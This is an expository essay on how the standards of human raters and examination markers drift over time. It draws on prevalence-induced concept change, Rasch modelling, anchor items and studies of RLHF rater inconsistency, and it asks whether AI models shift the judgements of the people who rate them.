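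Shankar and colleagues use one name for both kinds of change, but they matter differently for oversight. A developer who notices an unforeseen failure has learned something. A developer who relaxes "all" to "most" because the model keeps falling short looks more like the rater whose standard dropped from 10 to 8. But that change may also be sensible, because one stray common noun does little harm if the aim is to find out what a tweet is about.

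The paper concludes that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". It argues that even if the criteria settled after another hour or two, a new model could change them again, because people were adapting them to this model's outputs. It compares this to courts, which never quite finish defining their terms because new cases keep arriving.

A study of nine people, working mostly on one task, is weak evidence that it is impossible to set criteria before judging. A developer can set some criteria in advance, such as a 100-word limit, and never need to change them. A weaker claim seems right: nobody can list beforehand every way an answer might go wrong, and rules written in words turn out to be vague when an unusual case arises. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed their criteria a second time without seeing any outputs, so some of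 the added criteria may have come from thinking for longer.

### Later studies

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay people who had consulted a dietitian or had help with their studies. Before seeing any answers, everyone wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as advice on breakfast cereal or a hint for a pupil stuck halfway through an equation. They then read three answers to each request, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

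Criteria also drifted in this study. People wrote about as many new criteria after reading the answers as they had written before, and many of the new ones addressed mistakes in the answers. One dietitian added a criterion against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after an answer suggested them for weight loss.

But experts, lay people and language models also began adding criteria for features that the answers already had. After one answer opened with a verdict on the cereal, a dietitian decided that answers should say right away whether the product is an ideal choice. The dietitians wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before reading any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about visual layout rose from none to 1.4. Those about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, though this may only mean that the dietitians had already written them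 down.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether criteria that change during judging show drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a machine learning model learns the quirks of particular examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They advise developers to collect experts' criteria before the experts see any output, and to bring the experts back later to look slowly for errors. They cite teachers who write a marking scheme before reading any students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite teachers who revise the scheme as they mark. Most teachers presumably do both, and keeping the first version is useful because it lets somebody see what changed. Neither study tested whether the later criteria led to better judgements.

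Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found more stability. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, and the human-written idea was repeated in the second round without the researchers being told. The researchers scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark. Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall mark. These weights stayed stable, even though individual researchers often gave the repeated idea a different mark the second time. But the researchers couldn't add to the list of qualities, and they rated only seven ideas per round, far fewer than a rater would judge in a working week. The fixed list may have helped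 keep the weights stable, which would be a point in favour of fixed rubrics.

### When failures become rare

The two developers with the proper-noun rule relaxed it after seeing what the model produced. When failures become rare, people may instead become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For the first group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the second, half did so in the first 200 trials, and then the share fell in steps to 6%. By the last 200 trials, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had barely changed.

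Students who were told that blue dots would become rarer still widened their idea of blue, and so did students who faced a sudden drop instead of a gradual one. In an experiment with 91 students, one group was told to answer consistently, and another got the same instruction plus a chance at $10 for the five most consistent people. Both groups still widened their idea of blue. The paper's supplement measures each shift with a regression coefficient, which was about 22 for students with no instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the money. The chance of payment seems to have reduced the shift somewhat, while the instruction alone went with a larger shift. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

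The effect also appeared with more complex concepts. In one task, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As the share of faces from the threatening end of the range fell from 50% to 6%, they counted more of the neutral faces as threats. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

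A judge can therefore become stricter as the work being judged improves. Suppose a model invents a source in 20 of every 100 answers in January, but in only 2 of every 100 in June. By June, a rater who flags "unreliable sourcing" might be flagging answers that slightly overstate what a real article shows. If the share of flagged answers stays near 20%, the company may conclude that its training has achieved nothing. If it trains on the flags, the next model may learn to hedge every sentence. This example extrapolates from students judging dots to raters judging models. Raters who only choose the better of two answers probably have less of this problem, because they don't have to decide where "bad" begins.

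The rater who slid from 10 to 8 shows only one direction of drift. People may forgive a fault they see constantly and start noticing milder ones when it disappears. In both cases their standard moves towards what they have recently seen. A rater who drifts this way could report much the same approval rate whatever the model does.

This kind of change is sometimes right. Levari and colleagues observe that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees few assaults shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault. Big Think reports another example from Daniel Gilbert, who helped run the experiments, in which a doctor in an emergency room full of gunshot victims rightly tells a patient with a broken arm to wait. When the thing being judged is a model's answer, "helpful" is probably more like "ripe", since users can reasonably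 expect more as models get better, but "cites a source that doesn't exist" should keep the same meaning however rare it becomes, as "assault" should.

The direction of drift also depends on whether judges hear about their mistakes. People who search for rare things, such as guns in airport X-rays, usually miss more of them as they get rarer, which is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the conflict in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They ran the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the dots blue without feedback and fewer with it.

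Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and they compensate. People with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback did not widen their criterion after the feedback stopped. By analogy, a rater who never learns whether an approved answer was true should drift towards flagging more as failures get rarer. Someone who supervises an agent and hears about every needless interruption should drift towards flagging less.

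Later experiments have given mixed results. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites studies in which people widened their categories when judging women's body size but not men's. It also describes a 2022 follow-up by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme cases, so that borderline ones kept their relative position. This suggests that a developer might reduce the effect by mixing some thoroughly bad old answers into the raters' queue.

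Whoever runs the rating would have to introduce such a measure, because individual effort doesn't seem to be enough. In a Harvard announcement carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that being aware of the problem "is not sufficient to prevent it", and thought institutions might need safeguards.

### Was it learning or corruption?

A change in a rater's criterion isn't necessarily an improvement. In January, a rater might mark down any factual answer that gives no source. By June, after several thousand answers, the same rater might pass unsourced answers as long as they sound confident. The same ratings could have at least two explanations. The rater may have learned from looking up a few hundred unsourced answers, finding that they were right about as often as the sourced ones and that many cited articles were irrelevant. Or the rater may have stopped checking because looking things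 up took too long and the answers read well.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect the less flattering explanation. People evaluated several chatbots over three rounds, and as the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass. However, the researchers deliberately changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of exposure. The researchers also found that plausible-looking citations could hide errors, which slightly favours the rater's new view, since an answer with sources isn't necessarily sound.

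We could ask what the rater would have thought of the change in January. A company can come close to doing this by having raters write down at the start what evidence would make them stop demanding sources. The earlier opinion helps because a corrupted judge tends to approve of the corruption, as Bob does once he believes in conspiracy theories. But in January the rater hadn't seen the several hundred answers that might justify the change, and might have rejected it for that reason alone. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people who try to acquire a value, such as a love of classical music, before they can fully see what is good about it. They could never acquire it if they acted only on reasons they already grasped.

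It is better to ask the earlier self about how the criteria changed than about the new criteria. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. The January rater would surely have objected to a change caused by getting tired of looking things up, and accepted one caused by checking 300 answers. Somebody still has to find out which happened, and by June the rater may sincerely remember more checking than took place. January may also be a poor baseline if the rater had already spent a year reading an older model's answers.

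Another approach is to ask the rater for reasons. A colleague can check "I looked up 300 answers, and the unsourced ones were right nine times in ten", but not "they just seem fine now". In a well-known account of how such reasons should work, Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify rules of inference by adjusting them to the inferences they accept, and justify inferences by checking them against the rules. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgements fit together. The developers who changed "all" to "most" did this on a small scale.

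However, people can bring their criteria and judgements into equilibrium by lowering the standard of either. A rater who approves unsourced answers and has deleted the rule requiring sources is consistent. Rawls guarded against this in part by setting aside judgements people make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result. Setting aside such judgements could exclude much of the data from raters who earn more by working faster.

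The reasons people give for a judgment may also differ from the ones that led them to it. The evaluators studied by Oliveira and colleagues often confused correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether evidence supports the answer), so one of them might say "accurate" and mean "well written". Zhang and colleagues found that stated reasons matched judgments more closely. When they weighted each researcher's scores by the importance the researcher claimed to give each quality, the result strongly predicted the overall mark. But other weights might have predicted it fairly well too.

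Asking for reasons can also mean rejecting good judgement. Szymanski and colleagues found that people often struggled to turn their reactions into clear criteria. A dietitian may rightly distrust an answer without being able to say why.

### Other models and outside facts

Comparing models would help identify the cause. A company could randomly assign new raters to read answers from one of four models for three months, then have everyone score the same set of answers. If only the people who read model A stop asking for sources, something about model A probably caused the change. This design resembles Carroll and colleagues' measure of influence, except that it compares a model with other models instead of with no model. It would also help answer the question about overfitting, because it could show whether dietitians want the verdict first only after reading a model that puts it there.

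The result could still mislead. Model A may be more reliable than the others, in which case its raters have learned something true that the other groups had no chance to learn. Or all four groups may stop asking for sources because the models share a fault. If companies train on similar text and similar people's preferences, all of their models may have learned to sound confident.

The remaining option is to check the rater against the facts. A librarian who hasn't seen the ratings could look up 200 answers and record which are correct, and the company could then compare the January and June standards with those results. In the invented figures below, 160 of the 200 answers are correct.

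| Standard | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that match the librarian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the answer must have a source | 85 of 160 | 15 of 40 | 110 of 200 |
| June: the answer must sound confident | 150 of 160 | 30 of 40 | 160 of 200 |
| Approve everything | 160 of 160 | 40 of 40 | 160 of 200 |

The June standard matches the facts 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the January standard. The higher score alone doesn't show that the standard improved, because 80% of the answers are correct, and a rater who approved all of them without reading would score the same.

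Looking at the two kinds of error separately is more informative. Moving from the January standard to the June one saves 65 correct answers from rejection and lets through 15 more wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile if approving a wrong answer is less than about 4.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one (65 divided by 15). The trade might be reasonable for film trivia but reckless for drug doses. Someone has to judge how bad each error is, because that can't be determined from the librarian's results, and that person's judgment may have drifted too.

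Besides helping to make answers correct, a source lets readers check them for themselves. Readers lose this benefit under the June standard even if every answer is true. For tone or tact, there may be no outside fact to check. The librarian may also be using one of the models under test to look things up.

Even so, an outside check is the best of these tests for factual matters, and a company could run it on a few hundred answers a month. For matters of taste, the most useful test seems to be whether the earlier rater would have objected to the process, if the company keeps enough records to tell. Stated reasons and comparisons between models are better for working out what happened than for deciding whether it was good.

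### Rebuilding the ship at sea

All of these tests rely on something that could itself be wrong, such as the January rater's opinion or the librarian's reference books. Carroll and colleagues found a formal version of this problem when each of their eight notions of alignment failed for a person whose preferences can change. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must always rebuild their ship at sea, where they can replace any plank but only while the others keep them afloat.

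This advice is fairly practical for a company that employs raters. If the company changes the written guidelines, the pool of raters and the reference answers in the same month, nobody will be able to tell why the scores moved. If it changes only the guidelines, the same raters can score some old answers under both versions to show how the change affects scores. Neurath's comparison is weak in one respect, because sailors soon notice a leak but a lowered standard has no such obvious sign, so somebody has to review the standards on a schedule.

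### Is every standard as good as any other?

If there is no outside standard for checking a rater's criteria, a critic might say, then the June rater is no more wrong than the January one. This is the charge of relativism against second-order cybernetics. Von Foerster replied by distinguishing questions that a framework's rules already settle from questions that no rules can settle. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two is the first kind of question, and anyone who accepts arithmetic will get the same answer. He said that people have to choose an answer to the second kind, and that they are then responsible for their choice.

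Checking whether a cited article exists is much like checking whether one number is divisible by another. But people have to choose how many good answers they would reject to avoid approving one bad one. Von Foerster complained of institutions in which nobody can locate responsibility because everyone can say they were told to do it, and AI rating could easily become one. Raters follow the guidelines, the people who write the guidelines follow the preference data, and the data come from raters. Taking responsibility would mean that a named person picks a figure for this trade-off, such as 4.3, gives reasons for it and answers for the results.

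This answers the objection only in part, since a person can take full responsibility for a terrible standard. Von Foerster also classed the origin of the universe as undecidable partly because nobody was there to watch it, which is odd because astronomers have evidence about it. Similarly, even if nobody was watching when the rater's standard changed, scoring old answers again could show that it did.

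A stronger reply to relativism is that observers can correct one another, even if they are only partly independent. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of invented sources. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same source only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If half of each rater's misses instead have a common cause, such as a confident style that fools all three, that cause alone accounts for 10% of the invented sources, and all three will miss about 10.1%. That is much more than 0.8%, but about half of what a single rater would miss. Adding a hundred more raters with the same weakness would never bring the figure below 10%. Adding one person who isn't fooled by the confident style might.

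Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the judges share a weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, argues that a chain of models grading other models can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement or the demands of the task. Disagreement can be more useful because it shows a developer which criteria to examine, even if it doesn't show who is right. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, a language model that had read the nutrition answers added a criterion requiring the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar. A dietitian who had read the same answers wanted the term left out altogether.

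Judges who read the same outputs can lose this independence, as the converging criteria of the dietitians, clients and models suggest. A company that wants its judges to correct one another should therefore keep some of them away from the model for as long as it can, and record what they expect of a good answer before they read one. This will get harder as more people use chatbots at home, since a newly hired rater may already have read thousands of confident answers without sources.

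## Rater drift and how it is measured

Examination boards had to deal with judges whose standards shift long before AI companies did. A board may employ dozens or hundreds of markers for several weeks, and an essay marked on the last day should get the score it would have got on the first. Researchers in educational testing have developed ways to tell whether the essays or the markers have changed, and an AI company can use most of these methods.

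### Severity, consistency and drift

Severity is how low a rater's scores are compared with other raters' scores for work of the same quality. Consistency is how evenly the rater applies that severity from one piece of work to the next. Drift is a change in either over time.

Suppose an expert panel gives a set of similar essays 12 out of 20. A marker who gives such essays 10 every week is severe but consistent. One who gives them 9, 15, 11 and 13 is right on average but inconsistent. One who gives 12 in the first week, 11.5 in the second and 11 in the third is drifting.

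*Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a report for the English examinations regulator Ofqual, uses "marker drift" only for a clear trend and counts erratic ups and downs as inconsistency. The difference matters because erratic errors mostly cancel out over many essays, while a trend doesn't. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (2007), a study of American examination essays, uses the word more broadly, to include changes in accuracy and in how markers use individual points on the scale. A marker who begins to avoid the highest and lowest scores can keep the same average while separating good work from bad less sharply, so a chart of average scores would not show the change.

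### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate raters from the work they rate, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it gives

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − β_item − β_rater − d_k

P(k) is the probability that the rater awards score k, θ is the ability of the person who did the work, β_item is the difficulty of the task, and β_rater is the rater's severity. The term d_k is the difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to k, which may be greater from 4 to 5, for example, than from 2 to 3. For AI ratings, θ would be the ability of the model and β_item the difficulty of the request.

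If θ is 1.2, the item difficulty 0.3, the severity 0.4 and the step difficulty 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the two scores are equally likely. If the rater's severity then rises to 0.9, the right-hand side becomes −0.5. When the rater awards one of the two scores, the chance that it is the higher one falls from 50% to about 38%, although the work hasn't changed.

This version gives each rater one fixed severity. The simplest way to allow for drift is to subtract another term, β_t, for the date, but that describes only a shift that all the raters share. To follow individuals, researchers replace β_rater with β_rt, the severity of rater r in period t. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, adds a link between one period and the next:

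β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, σ_r)

A rater's severity today is yesterday's severity plus a random change, and σ_r is the typical size of that change for this rater. A rater may score only about thirty essays in a day, too few to estimate severity well, so it helps to include data from neighbouring days. The analyst must also assume roughly how common strong drift is, or try several assumptions and choose the one that best fits the data.

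Uto tried this on ten raters who each scored the same 134 student essays, a quarter of them on each of four days. Six of the ten barely changed. Two became somewhat stricter after the first day, and one moved up and down from day to day. Another, Rater 6, became more lenient, going from a severity of 0.44 on the first day to −0.02 on the third. Uto's version multiplies the right-hand side by 1.7, so for an essay on the borderline between two scores, Rater 6's change raises the chance of the higher score from 50% to about 69%. The raters differed from one another by more than any of them drifted, with first-day severities ranging from −0.94 to 0.44. As a check, Uto told three extra raters to change their severity, and the model's estimates showed those changes.

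The equation subtracts rater severity from θ, so if a better model raises θ by 0.5 and the raters' severity also rises by 0.5, every probability stays the same. Uto avoided this problem by giving each rater the essays in random order, so their average quality was about the same every day and a shift in the scores had to come from the rater. A company that stops collecting ratings of an old model once the new one is ready can't separate the two changes this way, because its raters never judge both models during the same period.

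### How far examination markers drift

Published studies of examination markers mostly find small drift, but its direction varies between studies. Baird and colleagues review several of these studies. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed ten markers of schoolchildren's writing for a week, and nine became more severe. Myford and Wolfe (2009) had 101 markers score 28 check essays and found that only a few markers drifted, in both directions, usually at a single check rather than as a trend. Leckie and Baird (2011) found no overall direction of drift in England's national tests, but they did find large swings within individual markers.

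*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, compares markers' scores on one of those tests, the 2008 writing test for pupils of about 14, with "true" marks set by expert examiners. On the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced markers were 0.4 of a mark too severe at the first check, and new markers were 0.9 too severe. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and the new ones by half a mark, so both groups had drifted closer to the experts' marks. On the longer task, severity generally showed no significant change. The markers knew when they were being checked and that they could lose their jobs over the results, so raters whom nobody monitors might well drift further.

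Rater drift can have a tiny effect on final results. Measurement Inc., an American testing company, estimates in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that drift over several rounds of testing changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales spanning more than 400 points. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, while essay scoring became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others.

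Baird and colleagues studied the marking of geography and psychology exams taken by English sixth-formers from 2009 to 2011. They found no evidence that markers changed during any one examination period, but psychology markers' severity in one year only weakly predicted their severity in the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national English-language examination from 2002 to 2014, also found that individual markers were unstable between years. Groups of markers became more stable when they kept the same members and less stable when many newcomers joined.

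AI developers often compare models released months apart, so year-to-year results are probably the better guide for them. Turnover can also change the average standard even when no individual rater changes, as when a contractor replaces half its raters between two models. A company that wants to know whether reading outputs changes its raters therefore has to follow the same people over time.

Drift could be a bigger problem in AI ratings than the examination figures suggest. Exam candidates write about as well each year as the year before, but AI models can improve a great deal in that time. AI raters can also spend months reading the output of a model that is learning from their ratings, whereas exam markers don't read the same writer for months. A small shift also matters more when a developer trains on it. An exam board can ignore drift that changes hardly any grades, but RLHF rewards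 a model for matching every consistent preference in the data, including one that the raters acquired by accident.

### The effect of the previous answer

Raters' scores also change over much shorter periods, because the last few pieces of work influence the next score. *Contrast* means the next score moves away from the earlier ones, so an average essay gets a higher score after low ones. *Assimilation* means it moves towards them, so the same essay gets a lower score.

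*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) examines 146,727 scores that 88 markers gave to 67,500 English essays over five days in a Chinese examination. The system assigned essays to markers at random, and at least two markers scored each one. After allowing for the student's results on other parts of the English test, a marker's next score tended to be higher when more of the marker's previous nine scores had been high, a pattern called assimilation. More experienced markers showed less of it.

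Earlier experiments usually found contrast. In one, Hales and Tokar (1975) placed the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones, and college students gave them higher scores after the poor ones. A possible explanation for the difference, offered in the paper on the Chinese examination and based on Attali (2011), is that professional markers work half-automatically through long queues and drift towards whatever score they have been giving, while untrained students in a short experiment compare the essays more deliberately. Attali also found that this assimilation weakened when more time passed between scores.

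But slow drift could explain part of the assimilation. If a marker is lenient all morning and strict all afternoon, neighbouring scores will resemble each other even if no essay affects the score of the next. That resemblance would also weaken with a longer gap between essays. The experiments are better evidence that earlier essays influence later scores, because the researchers chose which essays came first, but the raters were few and inexperienced.

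A company rating AI outputs should shuffle the answers before raters score them. If raters score 50 answers from an old model and then 50 from a much better new one, assimilation can make the new model's first few scores too low, or contrast can make them too high.

### Anchor items

Examination boards use a method called seeding, which is closely related to anchor items (old outputs that raters score again later). A chief examiner marks some answers in advance, and the computer adds them to the ordinary queue unlabeled, so markers don't know which ones they are. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, agencies use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, have the work scored again or dismiss the rater. They can also adjust the scores for the measured drift.

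Suppose a company has raters score answers from 1 to 5. Last year's model averaged 3.9 when it was new, and this year's averages 4.1, so the model seems to have improved by 0.2. The company then gives a sample of last year's outputs to today's raters, who give them an average score of 3.5.

| | Last year's raters | Today's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's outputs | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| This year's outputs | no score | 4.1 |

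The old outputs haven't changed, so the drop in their score from 3.9 to 3.5 means the raters have become stricter by 0.4. Today's raters put the two models 0.6 apart, which is the better estimate of the improvement. The apparent gain is only 0.2 because the stricter standard lowered the new model's score by 0.4.

If today's raters had instead given the old outputs 4.1, that would mean they had become 0.2 more lenient and the model hadn't improved. Without the anchors, the company would have seen 3.9 and 4.1 in both cases.

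Using more anchors gives a more precise estimate of drift. If chance alone makes the two scores for the same output differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with 100 anchors the standard error of the average change is 1/√100, or 0.1, and the company can be fairly confident that its raters' standard has risen by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. With 16 anchors, the range is about −0.1 to 0.9, so the standard may not have changed at all. The result can still be misleading, even with 100 anchors, if the raters score them all on one unusual afternoon. The anchors should also resemble the outputs that the company cares about. Baird and colleagues found that the exam board's seeded answers were too few and too unevenly chosen to show how reliable the marking was overall, because the board had designed them only to catch poor markers.

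Anchors show that a standard has moved, but not whether the new standard is better. In the writing test for 14-year-olds, the markers became more lenient. Comparing their scores with their own earlier ones would have shown only this change, but comparing them with expert marks showed that it was a correction.

### When anchors mislead

A rater who recognises an anchor and remembers scoring it 4 last year may score it 4 again to seem consistent, and the anchor will then hide a real change. Baird and colleagues cite research in which seeing the first mark biased the second, and a remembered mark could plausibly have the same effect. One remedy is to give each anchor to a rater who hasn't seen it before, but then differences between raters get mixed up with changes over time, so the company needs more raters and more anchors.

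Raters may also mark old answers down simply for being old, if they recognize stale facts or stock phrases they associate with an outdated model. Removing answers that depend on recent events would help with the stale facts but do little about the phrasing.

Contrast is harder to remove. A decent answer from last year may look poor between two excellent new ones. Suppose today's raters would have given last year's answers 3.8 if they had seen nothing else that day. Then only 0.1 of the 0.4 drop reflects a stricter standard, and the other 0.3 comes from seeing the old answers alongside the new ones. The new answers may have gained from the same comparison, so their 4.1 could be too high. Assimilation would pull the two sets of scores together and make the improvement look too small. The company can estimate these effects by randomly assigning raters to see only old answers, only new answers,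 or a mix of both.

Raters may also have changed on some qualities and not on others, as the essay markers in Measurement Inc.'s study did. For example, raters might now take marks off answers with no sources but otherwise judge as they did last year. Many of last year's outputs have no sources, so when today's raters score that year's outputs again, the average falls from 3.9 to 3.5. This year's outputs all have sources, so they average 4.1 by either standard. The model's improvement is therefore 0.2 by last year's standard and 0.6 by today's.

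Both answers are consistent with every number in the table. Subtracting the drift assumes that raters became stricter about all answers equally, which puts 4.5 in the empty cell. If they became stricter only about missing sources, the figure would have been 4.1. Separate scores for sourcing, accuracy and tone would show what raters became stricter about, provided the company also asked for them last year. Choosing between the two standards then depends on whether raters were right to start caring about sources.

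Anchors also can't test raters on faults that the old model never had. If last year's model couldn't run programs, its outputs won't show whether raters have become more forgiving of an agent that deletes a file without asking. The company has to add new anchors each year and keep some of the old ones, so that the sets for neighbouring years overlap.

Finally, the anchors may affect the raters who read them, because regularly seeing old failures might slow the widening of categories that Levari and colleagues found. That could be a benefit, but the company shouldn't assume that raters who never saw the anchors had stayed equally steady.

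### Inconsistent judgements in AI data

AI researchers have recently begun to check whether raters give the same judgment when shown the same item again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the responses in RLHF data don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled opinion.

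One study looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets with scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a request was. The researchers used a computer to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

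The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because it covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful than the other. Judgements still differed a lot in the three pairs with the same meaning, about 29% of them by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls 100, the highest harm rating, and rated a reworded version 0.

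The researchers found 44 cases of inconsistent ratings in PRISM in which the request, reply and model were all identical. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello", got an ordinary greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot. These labels are less firm than the scores because they rest partly on the researchers' own view of which content could support a preference. The cases also can't show how often ratings are inconsistent, since the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

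Rater inconsistency seems to affect results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Part of this may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

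None of this measures drift. The test doesn't measure direction, so it would give the same result whether people became stricter, more lenient or answered at random. The researchers also didn't test whether reading the models' replies had changed anyone. Their work does show how much noise an anchor study would have to overcome. The same person might rate the same greeting 10 or 100, which makes it useless as an anchor.

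In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may shift raters' preferences in a particular direction, toward answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. The paper sets out this hypothesis, five predictions, an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study. It uses invented numbers to show how the effect would work and contains no measurements of raters.

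If raters make 20% of their comparisons under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%, the overall chance is 53%. Collecting more data under the same conditions won't bring it back to 50%. In the usual reward formula, 53% corresponds to a lead of 0.12 points for the comforting answer.

Training can enlarge that lead. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other one by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

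Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain that a large workforce may give false confidence, because raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may change together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the 3-point shift much harder to measure accurately, though it doesn't cause the shift. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

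Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reported changes in accuracy within individual sessions. They used existing records of 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. The accuracy of 18 workers (0.7%) fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the second 100. Only nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. If every worker had stayed at the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance alone would have produced one or two such falls, so most of the 18 probably did change.

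The errors look like lapses of attention. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs before their accuracy collapsed. Another fell to about 15% correct around the middle of the session and then recovered completely. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

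One proposed system learns when an expert tends to be unreliable and passes fewer cases to that person at those times. With a simulated expert modelled on a worker whose accuracy collapsed, this raised the combined accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7%. The method works because each photograph has a correct label. A company can't use it directly on a rater who is judging tact, because it has no record of which judgements were right.

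### Fatigue, noise and the influence of the model

A rater's scores can change for several reasons, and each should produce a different pattern. Random noise has no direction, and its effect on the average shrinks as the number of scores grows. Fatigue should grow during a session and ease after a break. New instructions should produce a sudden change on a particular date among everyone who received them. If reading a model's outputs has changed a rater's standard, the change should persist overnight, grow with the number of outputs read, and differ between raters who have read different models' outputs.

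Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk advise auditors to control for the topic of the request, changes in the instructions and the model version. These controls are sensible for a study of stress, but anyone studying whether models change their raters needs to compare model versions, because adjusting for version could remove that effect.

Randomly assigning raters to different models, as in the earlier comparison of four models, is more informative if everyone scores the same anchors both before and after. Suppose two groups start by giving the anchors 3.9, and after three months model A's raters give them 3.5 and model B's give them 3.8. If the two models had affected their raters equally, both groups' scores should have fallen by about the same amount, so the extra 0.3 drop in model A's group is probably due to the difference between the models. The shared drop of 0.1 could come from fatigue, new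 instructions or something the models have in common.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether models change the RLHF raters who judge them. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency but did not look for its cause in the models, Mou and colleagues studied workers who were looking at photographs, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their proposal. The indirect evidence is better. Levari and colleagues showed in experiments that what people have recently seen can change where they draw the boundary of a category, and Hales and Tokar showed that it can change the score they give an essay. In a small study by Shankar and colleagues, some developers rewrote their criteria while reading a model's answers. It is therefore reasonable to expect that models change their raters somewhat, but nobody yet knows how large the change is, how long it lasts or which direction it usually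 takes.

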